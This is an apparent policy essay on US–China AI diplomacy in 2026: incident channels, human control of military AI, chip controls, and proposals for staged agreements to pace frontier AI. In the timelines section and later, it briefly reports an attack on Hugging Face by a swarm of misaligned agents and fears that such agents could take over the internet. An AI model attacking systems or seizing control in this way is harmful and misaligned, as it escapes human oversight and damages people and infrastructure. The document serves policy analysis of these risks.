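| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are close enough that officials must have negotiated most of the wording together. Oddly, they differ in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government published its version a day later and used "AI" throughout.

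The difference in wording hardly matters for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Most researchers, however, reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. A less friendly government in Washington that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could cite the text and say that the model involved was nowhere near superintelligent. Common definitions were supposed to be the easy first step, but the two governments have not yet agreed on a term. The mismatch is also a reason to check, when one government announces what both leaders agreed, whether the other has published the same thing.

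Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a post that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Kratsios evidently did not see the dialogue as preparation for a binding limit, although such a limit between two states need not be global governance.

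The visit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). This military channel would be separate from the one for AI incidents, though an accident involving a military AI system could fall under either.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test models before release and exchange practices for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and he thought the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). No senior American official has come closer to describing a sequence of steps, though Bessent did not mention limits on training or deployment.

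Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and he described the understanding in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
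- the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These three promises are very different. Suppose a general approves an attack by 500 drones, which then choose their own targets. He breaks the first promise each time a drone strikes a target it chose. Whether he has kept the second depends on whether one drone strike is a "major" action. He has kept the third, because a human launched the operation. Since 2012, American policy has required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, so the third promise would require nothing new of the Pentagon. The first would rule out weapons that both countries are developing.

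Beijing has not confirmed any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. By contrast, both governments published the nuclear principle in 2024. Chinese officials may think the general phrase covers weapons, or Xi may have agreed to less than Bessent reported. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

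BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's CNBC remarks include the phrase. According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into its definition.

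### A channel that nobody has described

The dialogue's next session was due in November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. By 5 December, there was no public report that it had taken place. The two officials in charge may have met quietly in Shenzhen, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. Both governments had also promised only an "exchange", and they could argue that the presidents' own conversation counted as one, though such a conversation would not settle how an incident channel works.

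The incident channel is even less defined, and its terms are less specific than those of the 1963 hotline agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The only hint of a threshold is in the American proposal, which covered incidents amounting to national security threats.

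Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can see what the model is doing, but it works badly for the open models that Chinese companies publish. If criminals in a third country download one and use it to shut down an American hospital, the Chinese developer may learn of it from the news. The American government would know first, but the channel Bessent described is for warnings about a country's own models.

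Chinese negotiators seem to know how much remains to be agreed. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, reported after the September summit that both sides had put off the specific questions until November for lack of time. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it said the governments needed to agree on what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour is a serious loss of control, and which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also wanted some consequence for a government that fails to report, which would make reporting obligatory rather than voluntary. No American official has publicly endorsed such a consequence.

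Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. They already have decisions to make there on tariffs and the trade truce, which expires in January. The simplest sign of progress on AI would be a short published text that names an office in each capital and gives one example of an incident each office must report.

### Chips tightened in the same week

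On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies had rented computing power to use chips they couldn't import. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy under licence, and Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the US had put Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia on its export blacklist.

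Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the talks. He argued that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and that keeping a human in charge of major operations had nothing to do with competition. His position is consistent if the aim is to avoid accidents while staying ahead.

The American chip rules are hard to reconcile with the hope that small agreements will lead to limits on frontier models. Any such limit would have to settle whether the United States keeps its lead, which the rules are meant to preserve. The rules also give China more reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than chips bought from Nvidia. In the week when the two countries' leaders talked about keeping AI under human control, the United States was doing more to widen the gap in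 computing power than to prepare to negotiate over it.

Still, China did not cancel anything over the new chip rules, as it had when it suspended talks on climate and arms control over Taiwan. Three days after the rules, Xi received Trump, called for more coordination on AI safety and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had complained about American restrictions. The public record fits two explanations. Keeping chips out of the AI discussion may have made it more durable, or Beijing may have had too much at stake in the trade truce to walk away and may have shown its displeasure by letting the November session slip.

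### Did 2024 help in 2026?

Trust is the least likely of the three mechanisms to have mattered. The 2024 statement gave neither side any behaviour to observe. The officials who might have formed a view of their counterparts in Geneva had also left, at least on the American side. Each government could easily check only whether the other turned up for promised meetings, and the record there is poor. The second round after Geneva never happened, the 2026 talks started more than two months after the latest date Bessent had given, and the November session has gone unreported.

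There is better evidence that early agreements set a precedent for later ones. Bessent's military understanding appears to extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to major operations in general. If Beijing confirms the understanding, it will be the clearest case so far of one AI agreement leading to a wider one. But the shared wording is weaker evidence than it seems. In October 2023, a month before Woodside and a year before Lima, China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain always under human control. Xi was repeating his government's standard phrase in 2026, and could have done so even if he had never discussed AI with Biden.

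The 2024 talks did allow supporters to ask governments to revive an existing dialogue, which is easier than starting a new one. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official AI dialogue at Davos in January 2026. It is unclear how much time this saved. The first talks took place six months after the leaders agreed to hold them, and the 2026 talks took place a little over four months after, but in 2026 officials could add the AI discussion to a trade meeting they were already holding.

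The Geneva AI talks lapsed without leaving an office, communication line or working group that the 2026 negotiators could use. The negotiators instead used the trade mechanism that the two governments had set up in May 2025 to contain a tariff war. By 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng had negotiated with each other for more than a year, and the trade talks had reached an eighth round. Failure in those talks would have cost both economies dearly. Infrastructure from earlier cooperation did help with AI in 2026, as the theory predicts, but it came from one of the highest-stakes disputes between the two countries.

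Under this arrangement, the AI dialogue will have no separate channel to continue in if the trade truce collapses in January. The negotiators also know more about tariffs than about model evaluations, and bargaining over soybeans could easily take time away from discussing incident thresholds.

The timing of the revival has more to do with new models and the leaders' own interests. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, which alarmed both governments. A month later, around the time of the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's best-known state think tanks, cited Mythos in arguing that AI risk had become a global problem. Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors, a response to the same kind of danger. A government can also want talks in order to learn about a rival it does not trust at all.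 *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July former American officials were arguing that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Mythos can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese experts already wanted talks. Zhao's appeal came three months before Anthropic disclosed the model, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February. The changes in the spring were probably greater American interest and a new schedule of summits. In *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), CSIS judged that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls, and that the May summit was probably the first of four that year. The two governments would need things to announce at these summits, and an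 AI dialogue offends few people and requires little of either government.

If Biden and Xi had never discussed AI, Trump and Xi would probably still have agreed to talk about it in 2026, and the incident channel, which did not develop from the 2024 talks, would look much the same. Only the military understanding might not exist. Nobody can be very confident of this, because there was only one earlier round of talks, and both the American president and the technology changed before the next. But supporters of starting small cannot yet point to a step in 2026 that clearly depended on one in 2024.

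### Forums that include both powers, and forums that don't

The two governments have also met in larger groups, with uneven attendance.

| Forum | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Co-sponsored both | Co-sponsored both | Non-binding texts on trustworthy AI and on helping poorer countries use it |
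| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member | Not a member | Joint tests of models |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | A declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| UN scientific panel on AI, created August 2025 | Voted in 2026 against appointing its members | Supports it | Regular reports by 40 experts |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

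The United States and China have signed the same texts mainly when those texts required little of them. More practical work has taken place without at least one of them. The safety institutes have run joint tests, but without Chinese laboratories. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 contains promises on testing and alerts that resemble Bessent's agenda for the bilateral dialogue. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has no deadlines. The United States and China did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share alerts with a group of governments that includes neither.

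A smaller group may still suit the two powers better on military questions. In September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a text in Seoul on responsible military AI. It called for human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would cover warning systems as well as the launch. China declined to endorse it. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower promise of human control over only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, to endorse further principles for military AI, but neither China nor the United States endorsed them.

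## Whether there is time, and other orders of steps

The United States and China have made slow progress since 2023. Whether it is too slow depends on how long earlier first steps took to lead to harder agreements, and on how much time governments have to reach such agreements on AI. The last column of the table counts each earlier interval from November 2024, as if the Biden–Xi statement that month had been the first step on AI.

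| First step | Harder agreement | Interval | Same interval from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2½ years | 2027 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5½ years | 2030 |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Treaty on conventional forces, 1990 | 15 years | About 2040 |
| Seismic experts' group, 1976 | Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 20 years | About 2045 |
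| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 21 years | About 2045 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Limits on the size of either fleet | None after 54 years | None |

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Only the ozone interval would end before then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Until AI research is automated, the paper explains, governments can limit dangerous AI by limiting training. Once a model that can do AI research exists, they would also have to control what people use it for, which requires much more intrusive checks.

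Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about an even shorter period. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

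These comparisons are rough, partly because the intervals depend on where the count starts. Counting from 1978, when the United States banned most CFC spray cans, would turn ozone's two and a half years into nine. In five of the six rows a harder agreement followed, so the table leaves out most of the first steps that led nowhere. The long waits were also mostly for politics to change. Once governments wanted a comprehensive test ban, negotiators wrote one in under three years. OpenAI's date is a company's goal, and nobody knows exactly when an agreement would come too late.

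Even so, a gradual approach looks slow. The eleven increases in the earlier worked example would take eleven years at one a year, and almost three years if there were one at each meeting between Trump and Xi and they met four times a year.

Delay also makes an agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform that many operations. If governments took two more years to agree and the trend held, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. To restore the two-year margin, inspectors would have to find everyone who owned two or more chips.

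More time may not be an advantage. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which secretive rivals are unlikely to offer without some arrangement. If she is right, the most useful early steps are those that let each side learn what the other has built.

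### Talks without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most cautious sequence. Technical experts from both governments would meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither side would give anything up. "Red lines and release restrictions" might come up eventually, but only after the meetings had restored a minimum of trust. They reject a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals. They think experts can make progress on narrow technical problems if nobody asks for concessions, whereas the Geneva talks of 2024 turned into an argument about trade.

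In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also proposes starting with methods of testing for extreme risks, and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". He thinks the conversation has become easier because Chinese institutions now take these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests, and a co-founder of Anthropic said their results were similar to his company's.

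The weakest part of this plan is the step from talks to red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander don't say how either government would know that it had enough trust. The governments would learn little about this from the exchange, which, like other first steps of its kind, requires little of either side. If the officials met every three months, they would have met only about five times by March 2028.

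Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" does not depend on trust. Each government would make AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. Meetings would help each side learn better methods and see what the other was doing. Sheehan says the meetings should build confidence that the other side understands the risks, since confidence in its intentions is unrealistic. An official who claims to take a danger seriously may be lying, but a few hours of technical discussion will often show whether anyone in that government has studied it. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's framing, so the two plans would look much the same for the first year or two.

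Parallel action avoids the problem of cheating because nobody has promised anything, but it covers only measures that a country would take alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 1 by running a safety test and gains 3. It will run the test whatever its rival does. Now suppose that a country loses 10 by holding back a powerful model for six months, while it and its rival each gain 6. If both countries hold back, each loses 10 and gains 12. If only one does, it loses 10 and gains 6, so neither will hold back without some assurance that the other will too. Limits on frontier models are probably closer to the second case. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would have to adapt quickly.

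Each country could extend the approach by regulating the other's products. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* suggests that the United States could require sites that distribute open models to check that foreign ones had passed American safety tests. China might adopt a similar system. Each government could enforce its own rule at home without a treaty, but it would have no control over models the other kept for its own use.

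### Pressure first

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants an agreement with real limits but doubts that small agreements would lead to one. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing won't accept limits while it believes it can catch up. He estimated that China was eight months behind in May 2026 and that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Chinese leaders would then have reason to accept limits in return for even modest limits on the United States, and would expect American AI to catch them if they cheated. Meanwhile, he would allow a dialogue confined to safety. He doesn't think the 2024 nuclear statement can serve as a model for harder agreements, because nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

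McGuire's plan also takes time. A lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month each month, even if the follower stops completely. Going from 8 months to 18 would take at least 10 months, or 20 if China kept advancing at half the American speed. Twenty months after the new chip rules of November 2026 is July 2028. By then the United States would have a larger lead to lose by accepting limits, and China would have had nearly two more years to develop its own chips.

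*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a different use of pressure. It argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal that slows both sides. This gives China a reason to agree, but only if it believes that Washington would lift the pressure. According to The Wire China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby wrote after a visit to China that the chip controls hadn't worked and that the United States and China should seek a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons.

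### Raising the hard subject at once

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks, urged American officials to discuss loss of control immediately. It proposed that they brief the Chinese side on the Hugging Face attack, answer questions, and then ask directly whether China was open to ways of slowing AI development.

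The think tank didn't expect a treaty. It proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a narrow definition of a security threat serious enough to require slower development;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control.

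Several of these are small steps that more cautious writers also favour, but here both governments would know from the start what the steps were for.

The argument relies on Beijing's self-interest. The Center for American Progress reasons that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry. That is a good reason for Beijing to want limits on American companies, but a weaker reason to accept limits on its own. The plan also needs an American government that wants to ask Beijing whether it would accept limits. On 8 September, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The talks that month produced a promised channel and a plan to meet again, but no definition of a serious threat.

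### Slowing down at home first

Amodei's September plan starts inside the companies, where independent evaluators would get roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate limits on the speed of AI progress, and governments would try to coordinate with China. Amodei wrote that these steps needn't happen strictly in order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to American legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

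Regulating domestic AI companies first helps because a government can hardly promise a rival that it will restrain companies it has no power to restrain. Evaluators already working inside those companies could also help check that an international promise is being kept, although Chinese officials would want some say in choosing them.

But domestic rules may not gain enough time for diplomacy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. He thinks safety will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he doubts the United States can leave international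 coordination until last.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

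A pause would be a much more convincing signal than a glossary, because a government that meant to exploit its rival would be unlikely to give up its lead to reassure that rival. But a pause would also put the United States in a weak bargaining position. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If Chinese negotiators knew this, they could gain by stalling.

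### A full agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start from the agreement they think is necessary and work backwards. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². It would also put nearly all AI chips in monitored sites and restrict research that could get round the limits. An appendix sketches six stages, which they present as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation.

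| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial transparency | The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification. |
| 2. Regular disclosure | Officials set up secure channels, disclose their most consequential AI systems and data centres in confidence each year, and give notice of large training runs. |
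| 3. Limits and tests | The two governments negotiate the ban on large runs and test ways to check how chips are being used. |
| 4. The treaty | The full agreement takes effect. |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers use the halt to work on alignment, and governments on misuse, unemployment and other problems. |
| 6. Superintelligence | Governments allow its development once they have solutions. |

The United States and China have done parts of the first two stages, but out of order. They have promised a channel, which belongs to the second stage, without the cyberattack pledge or the chip declarations from the first. The pledge would be an awkward first step because each side would give up a military option, and neither could easily prove who had carried out an attack. The failed 2015 promise on commercial hacking had similar problems.

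The largest jump is from the second stage, in which a government tells its rival about a training run, to the third, in which it negotiates a ban on such runs. Scher and colleagues list what the negotiators would discuss but not what would make them willing to agree. They also give no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next.

The stages differ widely in the size of training run they would cover. The treaty would forbid anyone to train models as large as some that companies in both countries have already published. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Draft American legislation and Chinese standards use thresholds near 10²⁶, a hundred times the treaty's limit. If the two governments began by giving notice only of runs above 10²⁶, negotiators would later have to lower that threshold by a factor of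 a hundred.

Scher and colleagues warn against waiting, because chips are spreading and training methods are improving, but they also propose working in stages, which takes time. They suggest stages because leaders don't yet have the political will for the whole treaty but could act on parts of it now. The final step could then be quick. Under their schedule, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the treaty's first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The authorities could meet this schedule only if they had already found most of the chips.

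Some critics doubt that any number of stages would lead to such a treaty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in arms control's "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to check compliance. They propose first making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or verifiable watermarks, and having a "cartel" of leading states and companies enforce the standards. This would make later checks less intrusive, but armies would have to give up some of the ordinary commercial chips and models that make military AI cheap.

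### What the Baruch Plan tested

Governments have tried to start with a comprehensive agreement before. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto punishments for violations. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would dispose of them once the controls were working.

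Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

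The Baruch Plan also had stages, and the two sides disagreed about their order. Under the American order, Soviet mines and factories would have come under foreign control while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building them. Any staged AI treaty will face a version of this dispute. If chip declarations come first, China reveals its data centres while American companies keep better models. If limits on training come first, the United States gives up its advantage before it can count China's chips.

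The plan's failure is weak evidence against starting with a large agreement, because Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb and Stalin would probably have refused any arrangement that stopped them. It is better evidence against McGuire's approach. An atomic monopoly was a greater lead than any he hopes for in AI, and the Soviets responded by catching up before accepting limits. Kimmel sees the same pattern today in China's nuclear build-up, which suggests to him that Beijing would rather reach parity than negotiate while behind.

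Smaller steps came later and didn't stop the arms race in time either. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and signed the partial test ban in 1963, but by then both superpowers had large arsenals.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would keep vetoes and so avoid the quarrel over them. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which must agree by consensus to any inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. To make up for this, the treaty would give both governments all the information the monitoring body collected and let each run its own checks, including with spies and satellites. China would find this easier to accept than the Soviet Union found Baruch's rule, but each country would depend heavily on its own intelligence services.

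### Having a draft ready for a crisis

Governments may accept limits on AI only after a frightening event. If so, the time before it is best spent preparing. The letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 can be read as a call for such preparation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) points out that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It calls this creating "option value", meaning that governments would be able to act later without having to decide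 now whether to.

The best historical support comes from 1963, when, as McGuire notes, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban within about nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He says that nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before then, but this overlooks the ban on nuclear explosions in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. He also leaves out that the idea of a hotline was already several years old, and that the United States and Britain had proposed two draft test bans in August 1962, two months before the crisis. One draft banned all tests and the other exempted underground tests. The two governments and the Soviet Union settled on a version of the narrower draft. The crisis made leaders more willing to agree, but the agreements they signed were ones that were ready and easy to check.

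How much preparation helps depends on how long a crisis keeps leaders frightened enough to accept limits. Suppose they stay willing for a year, but negotiators starting from nothing would need two. A draft treaty and a tested way of measuring training runs might cut that to nine months, which would be enough. If preparation cut it only to fifteen months, the negotiators would still finish too late. A half-finished verification system may therefore help very little when the crisis comes.

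The obvious weakness of waiting for a crisis is that nobody can choose when it happens. McGuire calls this a gamble on "a disaster terrible enough" to change Beijing's mind. The disaster might be so bad that an agreement comes too late, or one government might blame the other for it and refuse to talk, as Beijing did over the balloon in 2023. The Hugging Face attack was a mild test of whether a fright makes cooperation easier. Two months later, the United States proposed an incident alert system to China, but the attack may not have prompted the proposal, since Bessent had already announced AI talks in May.

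Opportunities can also disappear without a crisis. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that "cooperation possible today may not be achievable tomorrow", and points to companies that found ways around tariffs and export controls over the past decade. Chip owners could likewise find ways to evade a count of their chips if governments waited too long to start one.

### When small steps and a large attempt compete

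People who disagree about the long-term goal often propose the same first steps. Scher and colleagues want hotlines between American and Chinese officials and joint standards for testing whether models help with biological weapons. The Center for American Progress wants an emergency line, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to compare tests. A government that does not intend to halt AI could agree to any of these.

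Drafting the larger agreement can make the small steps more useful, because it helps negotiators see what they will need to measure, such as the number of computing operations in each training run. The small steps can also improve the draft. For example, a trial at one data centre may show that a method in the draft doesn't work while there is still time to replace it.

The two attempts compete for time when the same people have to do both. If Bessent and He Lifeng spend a session arguing about a halt to AI development, they may not settle who answers the incident line.

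An ambitious goal can also make a modest proposal look suspicious. Kimmel describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, and thinks China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it. If American officials presented an incident line as the first stage of Plan A, Beijing would have a reason to refuse a line that it otherwise wanted. Washington has similar suspicions, as Kratsios showed when he warned against a drift towards global governance. A small goal is risky too, because either government may want to talk and do nothing, as Kimmel notes, and endless meetings about testing would let it do that.

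A division of labour would reduce the conflict. Officials could set up the incident line and compare tests, while scientists and former officials drafted limits and tried out ways to check them, much as the seismologists in Geneva did for the test ban. But if the two groups lose touch, officials may agree to notices that leave out a figure the draft treaty would need, and experts may spend years perfecting an inspection that neither government would allow.
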